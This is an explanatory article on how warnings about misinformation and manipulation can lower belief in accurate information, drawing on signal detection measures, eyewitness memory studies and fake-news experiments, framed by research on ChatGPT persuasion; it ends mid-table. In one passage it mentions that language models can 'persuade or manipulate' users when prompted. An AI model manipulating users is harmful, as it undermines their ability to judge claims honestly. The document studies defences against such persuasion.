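# Do Warnings About Manipulation Also Lower Belief in the Truth? Generalized Skepticism, the Tainted-Truth Effect and AI Assistants That Defend Users

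## What is the tainted-truth effect, and how is it told apart from better judgement?

The tainted-truth effect occurs when a warning about false or manipulative information leads people to reject or forget accurate information. Psychologists named the effect in research on eyewitness memory, and fake news researchers later found the same problem with their own warnings. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because chatbots can change people's minds and warning users about them is an obvious protection. A warning that makes people harder to fool may also make them less willing to believe accurate information, and researchers who measure only belief in falsehoods cannot tell whether this has happened.

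In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and had them each discuss it briefly with ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM). The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without fabricating evidence.

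Suppose a Republican in this experiment believes that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT, this person reads that it learned from a lot of left-leaning material, that its answers may be biased against conservative positions, and that Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes it, once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler. ChatGPT then argues that the extra growth from a tax cut is usually too small to replace the lost revenue. This is the mainstream view among economists, and ChatGPT argues for it honestly, but after the warning the Republican is less likely to be persuaded.

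The figures cover all six economic topics and both parties, since Democrats read a matching notice about right-wing bias. Of the people who read no notice, 34.4% gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong partisan notice. Average movement toward the economists' view fell by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A milder notice that no AI system can be perfectly neutral made no detectable difference.

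ChatGPT argued only for positions that economists accept, so the partisan notice left people with somewhat less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had. The experiment doesn't show how well the same notice would have protected them from a chatbot arguing for the misconceptions. It might have reduced persuasion by the same amount, or by much more. Finding out would require testing both true and false claims, with a way to score the results together.

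### Kinds of warning

A *general warning* alerts people to falsehood or manipulation without identifying the claim it affects. For example, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had participants read that language models can "persuade or manipulate" when prompted, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

A *specific warning* is about one claim, message or speaker. Some of Orchinik and Rand's participants read the general warning and also read that the AI they were about to talk to had been instructed to get them to agree with a particular statement, such as that the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The notice about ChatGPT's partisan slant was also specific, because it was about one speaker.

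A *retrospective warning* reaches people after they have read or heard the information, as when a newspaper's readers learn on Tuesday that some of Monday's article was wrong. They can only go back over what they remember of the article and decide how much of it to keep believing, because it is too late to read it more carefully the first time.

Any of these warnings is valid if the information it discredits is false or misleading, and invalid if that information is accurate. A false alarm, meaning a manipulation warning placed on an honest message, is an invalid specific warning. General warnings are harder to classify. "Some of what you read online is false" is true, but it casts doubt on accurate and fabricated articles alike, so it is invalid for the accurate ones and valid for the fabricated ones. The ChatGPT notice is also hard to classify, because it discredited sound arguments even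 though DiGiuseppe and Robison used only authentic facts about Altman. They did tell participants afterwards that research on the direction of AI bias remains inconclusive.

In its strict sense, the tainted-truth effect is lower belief in accurate information from the source that the warning was about, such as other facts in the same article or other statements by the same speaker. *Generalized skepticism* is broader: it lowers belief in true and false claims alike, including claims from sources that the warning didn't mention. A user who reads the notice and then doubts ChatGPT's accurate statements about tax cuts shows the tainted-truth effect. If the same user also starts to doubt the newspaper and the encyclopedia, that is generalized skepticism.

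The tainted-truth effect and generalized skepticism also need different evidence. To find a tainted-truth effect, a researcher can compare belief in accurate information between people who got the warning and people who did not. To find generalized skepticism, the researcher has to show that belief fell for both true and false claims. The desired outcome is better *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Orchinik and Rand end their paper by asking for research on making people "more discerning rather than more generally skeptical", which assumes that researchers can measure the difference.

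### Separating discernment from doubt

The standard tool is signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, according to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator looks at a blip and decides whether it is a plane or static. Two operators might catch the same number of planes, one because they are good at telling planes from static and the other because they call nearly everything a plane. The theory measures this ability and this readiness to say "plane" separately.

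Put claims in place of blips. Show a person a set of true claims and a set of false ones, and ask of each whether it is true. Let H be the share of the true claims that the person accepts, and F the share of the false claims that the person accepts. A perfect judge has H = 1 and F = 0. Someone who flips a coin has H = F = 0.5. (The technical literature calls H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Some authors swap the roles and count a correctly spotted falsehood as the hit, so it pays to check which way round a given paper has them.)

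The theory assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less truthful. True claims seem more truthful on average, but some false claims seem more truthful than some true ones. The person sets a threshold on this scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Discernment is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim in how truthful they seem. *Response bias* is the position of the threshold, meaning the person's leaning toward answering "true" or "false" whatever the claim.

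To recover both from H and F, one converts each share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The function that does this is written z. A share of 0.50 gives z = 0, a share of 0.84 gives about 1, and a share of 0.16 gives about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first number, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures discernment. It is zero when people accept true and false claims equally often, and it rises as they accept true claims more often than false ones. The second, c, measures response bias, and a higher c means a more skeptical person. It is zero when the person rejects true claims as often as they accept false ones. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a preregistered plan for re-analysing studies in this field, uses the same formulas. It measures an intervention's effect as the difference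 in d' and in c between the control group and the treated group.

A high threshold for accepting or sharing claims does not show that a person can tell true ones from false ones. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe a study in which American partisans judged political claims in two ways. Participants separated true claims from false ones quite well when asked whether the claims were true. When asked whether they would share them, they were much more reluctant to say yes, but they were as willing to share a false claim as a true one.

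### A worked example

Suppose that before a warning, a group accepts 80% of true claims (H = 0.80) and 40% of false ones (F = 0.40). Then z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d' is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. The group tells true from false moderately well and leans a little toward believing claims.

After the group reads a warning, F drops from 0.40 to about 0.23, so people believe far fewer falsehoods. A researcher who had tested only false claims would report a success.

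Two different changes could cause that drop. One is pure distrust, in which the warning raises everyone's threshold by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else. True claims must meet the same higher threshold, so H also falls, from 0.80 to about 0.63. The other is better judgement, in which people have learned something about falsehoods in particular and H stays at 0.80.

| | H | F | d' | c |
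|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After: pure distrust | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.10 | +0.21 |
| After: better judgement | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| After: some of each | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.70 | +0.33 |

Pure distrust leaves d' unchanged, while better judgement raises it to about 1.59. In this respect, d' behaves as a measure of discernment should.

The measure c is more misleading because it rises in both cases, by 0.50 under pure distrust and by 0.25 under better judgement. It depends on the sum of z(H) and z(F), so lowering F raises c even if people still accept every true claim they accepted before. A paper that reports "the warning made people more skeptical" based on c alone has therefore not shown that anyone stopped believing a true claim.

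The bottom row shows why d' is not enough on its own either. Here people have become both better at telling true claims from false ones and more suspicious. Discernment is the highest in the table (d' = 1.70), so a reader who saw only d' would rank this warning above the one that produced better judgement. Yet people in this row reject three true claims in ten, up from two before the warning. Only H shows this directly, so researchers should always report it. H and F are also easier to understand than anything computed from them.

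(One technical reservation: the calculation assumes that impressions of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. A single pair of values for H and F gives no way to check that, so small differences in d' deserve less confidence than two decimal places suggest.)

### The mix of true and false claims

How much harm does pure distrust do? That depends on what people read. Overall accuracy is the share of all claims that a person judges correctly. If a fraction p of the claims are true, then

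accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Experimenters usually show equal numbers of true and false claims, so p = 0.5. With that mix, the group in the example starts at 70% accuracy and stays at about 70% after a warning that only increases distrust. The warning looks harmless because the true claims the group now wrongly rejects almost exactly cancel out the false ones it now rightly rejects.

Change p to 0.9 and the picture is different.

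| | Accuracy, half the claims true | Accuracy, 90% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 78% |
| After: pure distrust | 70% | 65% |
| After: better judgement | 79% | 80% |
| After: some of each | 79% | 72% |

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true and 100 are false. Before the warning, the group accepts 720 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. After it, under pure distrust, the group accepts about 570 true claims and 23 false ones. The warning therefore leads it to reject about 17 more false claims and 150 more true ones. Even the group that became better at telling true claims from false ones, as well as more suspicious, falls from 78% accuracy to 72%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the same change would have looked like a clear success.

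Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that researchers must test true news items alongside false ones. Explicitly false content is rare on social media compared with true content, so an intervention that lowers belief in everything mostly lowers belief in true stories. They warn that an intervention that looks effective on false items alone can do more harm than good. They add that disbelieving a true claim is often the same as believing a false one. For example, a person who rejects accurate reports that a vaccine works has in effect come to believe that it doesn't.

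One fair objection to relying on the 90% figure is that accuracy treats every error as equally bad, when believing some falsehoods is much worse than missing a truth. A person who believes a fraudulent investment pitch, for example, may lose their savings. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers may weight the errors differently, provided they commit to the weights before running the study. In the example, believing a falsehood would have to be nearly nine times as bad as rejecting a truth before the benefits of pure distrust matched its harms. That ratio is high for ordinary news, but perhaps not for fraud.

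The other objection is that credulous people score well on accuracy when most claims are true. Someone who believes everything has no discernment, but scores 90% on the 90% mix and beats every group in the table. Accuracy at a realistic mix is therefore a useful check on whether a warning does net harm, but a poor goal in itself. The realistic mix also varies by setting. A conversation with an AI that somebody has set up to deceive may contain far more falsehood than a newspaper does, and the more it contains, the less harm distrust does.

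### Why difference scores mislead

All of this assumes that people answer "true" or "false". Many researchers instead ask for a rating, say from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and subtract the mean rating of false news items from the mean rating of true ones. They call the difference discernment. If ratings of false news fall by more than ratings of true news, discernment rises, which seems to show that people have become better at telling them apart.

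Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this does not follow, starting with an example from essay marking. Higham began his career in Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. His first batch of British marks was much too high, so he marked the essays again, aiming for an average near 62%. His opinion of each essay stayed the same, but he converted those opinions into lower marks.

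People who rate headlines do the same. A seven-point scale needs six thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings, and raters can put them wherever they like. Higham and colleagues calculated how average ratings change when only the thresholds move and discernment stays fixed at one standard deviation.

| How people use the 1–7 scale | Mean, true items | Mean, false items | Difference |
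|---|---|---|---|
| All seven ratings, no leaning | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Stricter throughout | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no leaning | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

The people in all three rows are equally good at telling true from false, but the difference score more than doubles from the top row to the bottom one. It rises only because people use the ends of the scale more.

The middle row differs from the top row only by a rise in suspicion, yet ratings are 1.75 points lower for true items and 1.94 points lower for false ones. This is a problem for research on warnings, because a researcher who found this pattern after a warning would probably mistake it for improved discernment, since belief fell more for false news than for true news.

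Higham and colleagues recommend a measure that ignores the numerical value of the ratings. One calculates H and F counting only a rating of 7 as acceptance, then counting both 6 and 7, and so on down the scale. Plotting each H against its F traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it measures discernment, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. Stricter raters produce points further down the same curve, so the area stays roughly the same. Across the three patterns in the table, it varied by only 0.019.

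Guay and colleagues, by contrast, recommend the difference score as the main outcome, with the effects on true and false items reported separately beside it. Separate reporting fixes much of the problem, because readers can then see in the middle row that ratings of true items collapsed. But separate averages cannot show whether discernment also improved, and on that question Higham and colleagues have the stronger argument. The choice of measure matters in studies that train people to spot manipulation. Higham and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment and found that an apparent gain in discernment was only a shift toward doubt. However, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to 33 experiments and did find better discrimination.

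### Where people start from

The group in the worked example began with a slight lean toward belief, but real people shown news in studies mostly lean toward disbelief.

The best evidence comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. Pfänder and Altay included only participants in neutral control conditions, so the results describe judgement without any warning or training.

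They computed two quantities. Discernment was the mean rating of true news minus the mean rating of false news. *Skepticism bias* compared the two kinds of error: how far ratings of true news fell short of the top of the scale, minus how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. Their own illustration shows why they wanted both. Suppose people in one study accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and people in another accept 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 points in each. But the first group does no better than a coin on true stories, and the second does no better than a coin on false ones. (In signal detection terms d' is 0.84 for both, with c at +0.42 and −0.42.)

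Discernment was large. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by d = 1.12, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in that direction. Here d is Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and is not the same as d'. Skepticism bias was smaller, at d = 0.32, meaning that people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. Among the participants for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings, about 80% showed positive discernment, but only 59% showed skepticism bias.

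These are averages of ratings, the kind of figure that Higham and colleagues distrust. Pfänder and Altay also ran a signal detection analysis on the studies for which they had the raw data, and both findings held.

The effect of a warning depends on this starting point. In the worked example, pure distrust left accuracy at 70% with an even mix, but only because the group began on the credulous side and ended about equally far from balance on the skeptical side. A second dose of the same size would lower H to 0.44 and F to 0.11. Accuracy would then drop to 67% with an even mix, and to 48% when nine claims in ten are true. When people already lean toward doubt, further distrust reduces their belief in true claims more than their belief in false ones. Pfänder and Altay similarly conclude that there may be more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news.

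In 31 samples, participants had rated both news that favoured their own political side and news that favoured the other. They discerned about equally well in both cases, but their skepticism bias was 0.58 for disagreeable news and −0.20 for agreeable news, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference came more from resisting disagreeable news than from accepting agreeable news too readily. Gawronski and colleagues call this difference in thresholds *myside bias* and measure it by computing c separately for agreeable and disagreeable claims. If a warning left people's trust in agreeable claims unchanged but gave them another reason to dismiss disagreeable ones, an overall c would hide that pattern. The Republican who learned that ChatGPT leans left, just before it argued against tax cuts, could easily have used the warning this way.

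It is unclear how far the skeptical lean extends beyond these experiments. Nearly all the false items came from fact-checking sites, which choose stories that can be shown to be false, and participants knew that their task was to judge accuracy. Headlines with pictures also drew more skepticism than plain text. The most telling evidence comes from three American studies, with 10,170 participants in total, in which researchers automatically collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had people rate them soon afterwards. Discernment in those studies was lower than the overall average, and participants leaned toward credulity. For readers of headlines like those, a warning that only raised suspicion might bring the two kinds of error closer to balance.

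## What happens when people are warned about something they have already read?

Psychologists studying eyewitnesses were the first to find that warnings can do harm. An eyewitness can check a claim against what they saw, while someone reading a headline usually has nothing to check it against.

In a 1970s experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a traffic accident, one of which included a yield sign. Some participants then answered a question that mentioned a stop sign in passing. On a later memory test, these participants remembered the slides less accurately than the others did. Psychologists call that difference the *misinformation effect*. Other researchers put the false details in a written account of the event, mixed with true ones.

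To study retrospective warnings, researchers tell half the participants that the account they have read contained errors, or may have, usually just before the memory test. If the account did contain errors, the warning is valid and should help. To look for a tainted-truth effect, researchers give the same warning to people who read an entirely accurate account, and compare them with people who read that account without a warning. If the warned group gets fewer answers right, the warning has done harm.

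The second comparison matters in police work. An officer about to interview a witness seldom knows whether the witness has picked up false information from other people or the press. The officer can warn every witness, but some of those warnings will be invalid.

### The benefit and its price

Valid warnings work fairly well. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 papers in which the warning came right before the test. Without a warning, people remembered 74.7% of the details on which nobody had misled them and 51.5% of those on which somebody had. With a warning, the figures were 71.4% and 63.3%. The gap shrank from about 23 percentage points to 8. (Measured in odds ratios, which Blank and Launay prefer, the warning cut the effect to 43% of its usual size.)

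The same figures give a first estimate of the harm a warning might do. Warned people gained 11.8 points on the misleading details and lost 3.3 points on the others. The loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Blank and Launay call it negligible.

That probably makes warnings look better than they are. If the slides showed a hammer, the later account might have called it a hammer, called it a tool or left it out, depending on the experiment. Only the first version contained a true detail that a suspicious reader could reject. Blank and Launay had to average over all three, and they had only 16 comparisons from eight papers.

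There was also a theoretical reason to expect little harm. Echterhoff, Hussy and Hirst (2005), in *How eyewitnesses resist misinformation*, ran four experiments in which the warning discredited the person behind the later account. In one, participants learned that the account of a car accident was the driver's own testimony in court. The warning reduced the misinformation effect whether it called the source untrustworthy or incompetent. Warned participants also took longer over details from the account and rated the qualities of their own memories more accurately. Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that warned people examine their memories more thoroughly rather than simply setting a stricter threshold for saying yes. In signal detection terms, this would be better discernment with no change in response bias, so warned people should still accept true details.

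Two of the three psychologists later tested directly whether warnings also weaken memory for true details, in three experiments from 2007 that gave the tainted-truth effect its name. Compared with unwarned participants, warned participants recognized fewer of the event details that the later account had described truthfully, but only when those details were peripheral. A warning is unlikely to make a witness to a robbery give up the memory of a gun, but it might well make them give up the memory of the color of the robber's bag.

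The loss remained in the second experiment, where the warning was an instruction to work out where each remembered detail had come from, and in the third, which made the later account easier to recall. The researchers concluded that the account had not damaged people's memories. Warned people were looking for anything that might have come from the suspect source, and true details can seem to have come from it too.

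Accurate memory suffered more when the warning discredited a person than when it said plainly that the account contained errors. Yet in Blank and Launay's analysis, discrediting the source protected people no better than other warnings did. Attacking the speaker's character may therefore do more harm to accurate memory without adding any protection, though this is tentative because few studies have used the method.

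### Witnesses who care

The first replication came from Poland. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2010), in *Warning against warnings*, played 349 high-school pupils a radio debate about a plan to make university students pass a general final exam before graduating. Half the pupils heard that the reform would start within two years and so affect them, and the rest heard that it was planned for 2018, too late to affect them. Fifteen minutes later, everyone read a description of the debate that was either accurate or wrong on 13 points. Half of each group were then told that a few details in the text did not match the recording, and that they should answer questions only from the recording.

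The warning helped the pupils who had read the misleading text and hurt those who had read the accurate one, but the benefit was much larger. Szpitalak and Polczyk reported a partial eta squared of 11% for the benefit and 2% for the harm. Partial eta squared is the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that a factor accounts for.

Szpitalak and Polczyk had predicted that the harm would fall mainly on pupils with no stake in the reform, who presumably remembered less of the debate. Instead, it rose to 7% among pupils who expected to sit the exam and was not detectable among the others. In the involved group, pupils who had read an accurate text and received a false warning did worse than pupils who had read a misleading text and received a true one. The researchers suggest that the uninvolved pupils ignored the warning along with everything else. The involved pupils had read the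 text carefully and found no errors, because there were none, so they could not tell which details to distrust and may have discarded many.

Losing the help of an accurate text apparently doesn't fully explain the warned pupils' lower scores. Szpitalak and Polczyk tested another 60 pupils who heard the debate and read nothing afterwards, and these pupils scored about as well as those who read the accurate text without a warning. If the text added little, ignoring it should have lowered scores only slightly. The warned pupils seem to have doubted things they would have got right from the recording alone. Their confidence also fell, whether or not the text had misled them.

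### From witnesses to political news

An American experiment in April 2017 applied the design to political news. The 434 adults in the final sample, recruited online, believed they were in a study of color and memory. They watched a four-minute C-SPAN video of three members of Congress speaking about health care, a United Nations resolution on Israeli settlements and a new subway line in New York. After some unrelated questions, they read one of three versions of an invented news article about the speeches. One version was vague and included none of the facts they would be tested on. Another reported 20 of those facts accurately, and a third reported nine accurately and got 11 wrong. Half the participants then saw a notice, with the word "warning" in red, that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the video.

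People who read the vague article got 59% of the questions right. An accurate article raised this to between 72% and 76%, while the misleading one lowered scores to 46% on the facts it got wrong. The table shows how the warning changed these scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the warning had no effect.

| Article | Facts tested | Warning true of these facts? | Change in correct answers |
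|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The 11 it got wrong | Yes | +6.0 points (p = 0.06) |
| Misleading | The 9 it got right | No | −4.4 points (p = 0.22) |
| Accurate | The same 11, now correct | No | −4.9 points (p = 0.12) |
| Accurate | The same 9 | No | −8.4 points (p = 0.02) |

The valid warning was better at making people reject false details than at helping them recall the true ones. Warned readers of the misleading article chose its false answers 25% of the time, compared with 33% without a warning, but they regained less than half of the accuracy they had lost by reading the article.

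The invalid warning erased between a third and a half of what readers had gained from the accurate article. Warned readers still scored 68% to 70%, well above people who had read the vague article, so the accurate article remained more useful than no information even after the warning. Some warned readers had evidently become unsure, because the share of questions on which they chose "none of the answers are correct" rose from about 7% to 15%.

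Only one of the three losses in the table is statistically significant on its own. The warning's harm to readers of the accurate article also did not differ reliably from its effect on readers of the vague article, who had no details to discard. All three estimates are in the same direction and agree with the earlier experiments, but the effect on memory is small, and this experiment alone would be weak evidence for it.

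The warning more clearly damaged the article's credibility. Participants rated the article on eleven qualities, such as accuracy and trustworthiness, using a five-point scale. The warning lowered the vague version's average rating by 0.59 points and significantly lowered the ratings of the other two versions. Without the warning, people found the accurate version as credible as the C-SPAN video.

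The benefit of a warning on a partly false article therefore has to be weighed against its harm. If every fact counts equally, the figures for the misleading article imply that the warning does more good than harm only when there are fewer than about 1.4 true facts for each false one. Blank and Launay's averages give a limit of about 3.6. Both limits are imprecise because they depend on a loss that could be zero. But an ordinary newspaper article with one mistake has far more true facts than either limit, so a warning that does not identify the mistake could easily leave readers worse informed.

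### Would a more precise warning cost less?

Blank and Launay sorted warnings into four levels of precision and found that precision made no reliable difference to how well warnings protected people, although some levels rested on very few studies. The vaguest warnings say that an account might contain errors, as when participants in one experiment learned that an inexperienced police cadet had written it. More precise warnings say that the account does contain errors, or that none of the right answers appear in it, and the most precise name the false detail.

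In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017), warnings given after reading worked when they identified the questions on which people had been misled. In the first experiment, 48 students saw slides of a staged murder, each followed by a short description with one false detail. All of them read a general warning before the test. For half the students, the test questions were also colored red if the description had misled them on that point and green if it had not. The misinformation effect disappeared in this group but persisted among students who had only the general warning. A second experiment found the same pattern when participants had to recall the details for themselves.

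Part of the explanation is that people given a general warning have to find the errors themselves. The students noticed only 38% of them. When students who got only the general warning missed an error, they chose the false answer more often than the true one.

Precise warnings should also leave belief in true details intact, because a green question signals that there is no need for suspicion. The students' reports hint at this. Those given only the general warning claimed to have noticed a discrepancy on 10% of the questions where none existed, compared with 1% for those who saw the colors, though the colors practically gave the answer away. The experiment can't settle the matter because it had no unwarned group. Its harmless descriptions also left the critical details vague or omitted them, so they contained no true version for a warning to taint.

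Blank and Launay point out that precise warnings also have a practical limit. An interviewer who already knows which detail is false would recognize it if the witness repeated it, so the warning is hardly needed. The difficult case is when nobody knows which details are false.

Explaining the warning may help. In three papers, experimenters told participants why the account contained false details and how the experiment worked, and no significant misinformation effect remained. Szpitalak and Polczyk propose a different extended warning, meant to reduce the loss of true details. Interviewers would ask witnesses to rely on their own memories because outside sources may be wrong, but would tell them they could use outside information that agrees with what they remember. In *Protecting against misinformation*, Kękuś, Dziubańska and colleagues found that an extended warning eliminated the influence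 of a fellow witness's errors, while two other methods only reduced it. This result concerns protection from errors, however, and a warning can protect people completely while still making them lose true details.

### One source, one sitting

The memory tests in these experiments measure what people report was in the video or recording, which differs slightly from what they believe is true. A pupil who remembers a correct detail only from the text, and has just been told to use only the recording, would be following instructions by leaving it out. That lowers the pupil's score, even though the pupil may still believe the detail. The credibility ratings in the C-SPAN experiment are closer to a measure of belief, and they showed clear harm.

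Participants rated the video as well as the article, and the warning about the article did not significantly change their ratings of the video. This is only weak evidence that the warning did not immediately cause generalized skepticism, because participants had watched the speeches themselves, had little reason to doubt a recording of them, and did not rate any other newspapers.

In *When does warning help and when does it harm?*, Szpitalak and Polczyk came a little closer to everyday life by giving participants two later accounts of the same event. The tainted-truth effect appeared when the researchers varied the truth of the first account, and the warning eliminated the misinformation effect when they varied the truth of the second. The participants' answers still concerned a single event, so they cannot show whether the warning made people trust accounts of other things less.

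It is also unclear how long these effects last. The C-SPAN experiment took people 16 minutes on average. Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues followed people for a week in two experiments on misinformation that was later retracted. Retrospective warnings did not reduce reliance on the misinformation. Advance warnings did, but their protection weakened over the week, even though people still remembered the retraction. Distrust of a source might fade in the same way, or it might outlast the memory of the warning that caused it. To find out, researchers would have to bring people back days later and ask them about a newspaper that the warning had not mentioned.

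## Do general warnings about fake news lower belief in true news?

General warnings about fake news sometimes lower belief in true news slightly. Several survey experiments found that people believed true headlines less after a warning, while others found no change. The warnings also reduce belief in false headlines only slightly, so even a small loss of belief in true ones could outweigh the benefit.

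In most of the eyewitness experiments, the warning came after the misleading account, but in the news experiments it usually came before people had read any headlines.

### General warnings and tags on single headlines

In April 2017, Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of its users' News Feeds. It was already adding a "Disputed" tag to individual stories that fact-checkers had debunked. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a May 2017 experiment with 2,994 Americans from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

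Their general warning, designed to imitate Facebook's, alerted people to misleading articles and advised them on recognizing false information. Participants then saw nine political headlines that looked like Facebook posts but did not name a news outlet. Three were true, such as the confirmation of Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Six were false, such as the claim that Donald Trump had plagiarized *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. For some participants, four of the false headlines carried a tag citing two American fact-checking organizations, which read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Participants rated each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

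The table compares each group with people who saw neither a warning nor tags. In the rows with tags, the middle column covers only the false headlines that had a tag.

| What participants saw | Change in ratings of false headlines | Change in ratings of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning only | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags only | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tags only | −0.34 | +0.03 |
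| General warning and "Disputed" tags | −0.28 | +0.03 |
| General warning and "Rated false" tags | −0.39 | +0.05 |

A loss of 0.12 points is equivalent to 12 readers in every 100 rating a true headline one step lower, say "somewhat accurate" instead of "very accurate", while the other 88 keep their ratings the same. On false headlines, the general warning's effect was equivalent to 8 readers in 100 moving down one step. Both changes are statistically significant, but they do not differ reliably from each other. People believed both kinds of headline a little less, which is the pattern of generalized skepticism.

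The tags lowered belief in the false headlines three to four times as much as the general warning did, without detectably lowering belief in the true ones. Without a tag or warning, participants rated the false headlines somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time. That share fell to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag.

The bottom two rows are sums of the separate effects reported in the paper. The general warning lowered belief in true headlines among people who saw no tags, but made almost no difference among people who also saw "Rated false" tags. This contrast is statistically significant. The contrast with "Disputed" tags points the same way but could be chance. Perhaps readers who can see which headlines are suspect feel free to trust the rest, much as students in the murder-slide experiment could trust their memory on the questions marked green. One interaction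 in one experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, so somebody should try to replicate the result.

If tags make untagged headlines look more credible, they may do the same for false headlines that fact-checkers have not yet reached. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand call this the implied truth effect and found a small one. Clayton and colleagues estimated that belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 and 0.04 points, which is similar in size to Pennycook and Rand's result but not distinguishable from zero. Tags may therefore do harm by making people believe too much rather than too little.

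### Does the doubt reach other subjects?

*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, 2023) had 1,305 American participants each read one article and then rate the credibility of four real news items, shown without source names, from 0 to 100. The researchers used only true headlines because most news that people read is true, and because they worried that false headlines might arouse suspicion by themselves.

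Some participants read a warning that "our current information environment is threatened by the spread of misinformation". Others read an article containing misinformation, either alone or followed by a fact-check. Another group read a reassuring message that misinformation can be harmful but people encounter relatively little of it, and that it should not make them distrust all news. The control group read about the restoration of a painting.

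People who read the warning, an article about the dangers of false news, found the true headlines significantly less credible than the control group did, and so did people who read the article full of false news. The fact-check group did not differ significantly from the control group. People who read the reassuring message did not find the true headlines more credible than the control group did, but they trusted them more than readers of the warning did.

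Half the participants read a warning about climate misinformation and then rated four headlines, all about climate change, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were studying. The other half read the general warning and then rated headlines about climate change, politics, science and health. The results were similar in both halves, so the doubt does not seem to depend on the warning and the headline being about the same subject.

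The experiment included no false headlines, so it cannot show whether the warning had any benefit that might offset this loss. It also cannot show whether the warning made people doubt all news equally or doubt false news more. Participants were not very trusting overall. Their average credibility rating across all groups was 55.7 out of 100, even though all the news was true.

### Smaller effects and null results

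Media literacy messages combine a general warning with advice on how to judge news. *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation* (Hameleers, 2023) tested one on 377 people in the United States and the Netherlands. It urged readers to "spot fake news" by checking the source and looking for logical arguments and facts that match reality. Each participant then read one message about immigration, either accurate or false, and rated its credibility on a seven-point scale.

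| | False message, no warning | False message, after warning | True message, no warning | True message, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 3.93 | 3.72 | 4.21 | 3.95 |
| United States | 3.50 | 3.47 | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Netherlands | 4.33 | 4.02 | 4.06 | 4.02 |

Across both countries, credibility fell by 0.21 points for the false message and 0.26 for the true one, but neither drop is statistically significant. Americans initially found the true message more credible than the false one, and the warning roughly halved that gap by lowering belief in the true message. Dutch readers, by contrast, initially found the false message slightly more credible, and the warning mainly lowered belief in that message.

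Hameleers treats the American drop as a significant and harmful side effect. That may be right, but each combination of country, message and warning had only about 47 people, and the study used only one true text and one false text. The Dutch ratings suggest how much the choice of texts matters, because a warning can help more when readers find the false text more believable than the true one.

A larger experiment found nearly nothing. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, a study that first appeared online in 2023, gave 1,105 Americans one of four media literacy messages or an unrelated article about a Rembrandt painting. The conventional message had the title "How to spot fake news and misleading information" and gave tips such as "Be skeptical of headlines". A reassuring alternative, "How to recognize trustworthy and accurate information",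 offered similar advice but added that most regular news can be trusted. Each came in a version about news in general and a version about the war in Ukraine. (The researchers call the Ukraine version specific, but it did not identify any false claim, so by the definitions used here it is still a general warning.)

Participants then rated eight true and eight false headlines as "true", "false" or "unsure". Each "true" answer counted as +1 and each "false" answer as −1, so the total belief score for each set could range from −8 to +8.

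| Message | Change in belief, false headlines | Change in belief, true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, news in general | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Conventional, Ukraine | −0.24 | −0.19 |
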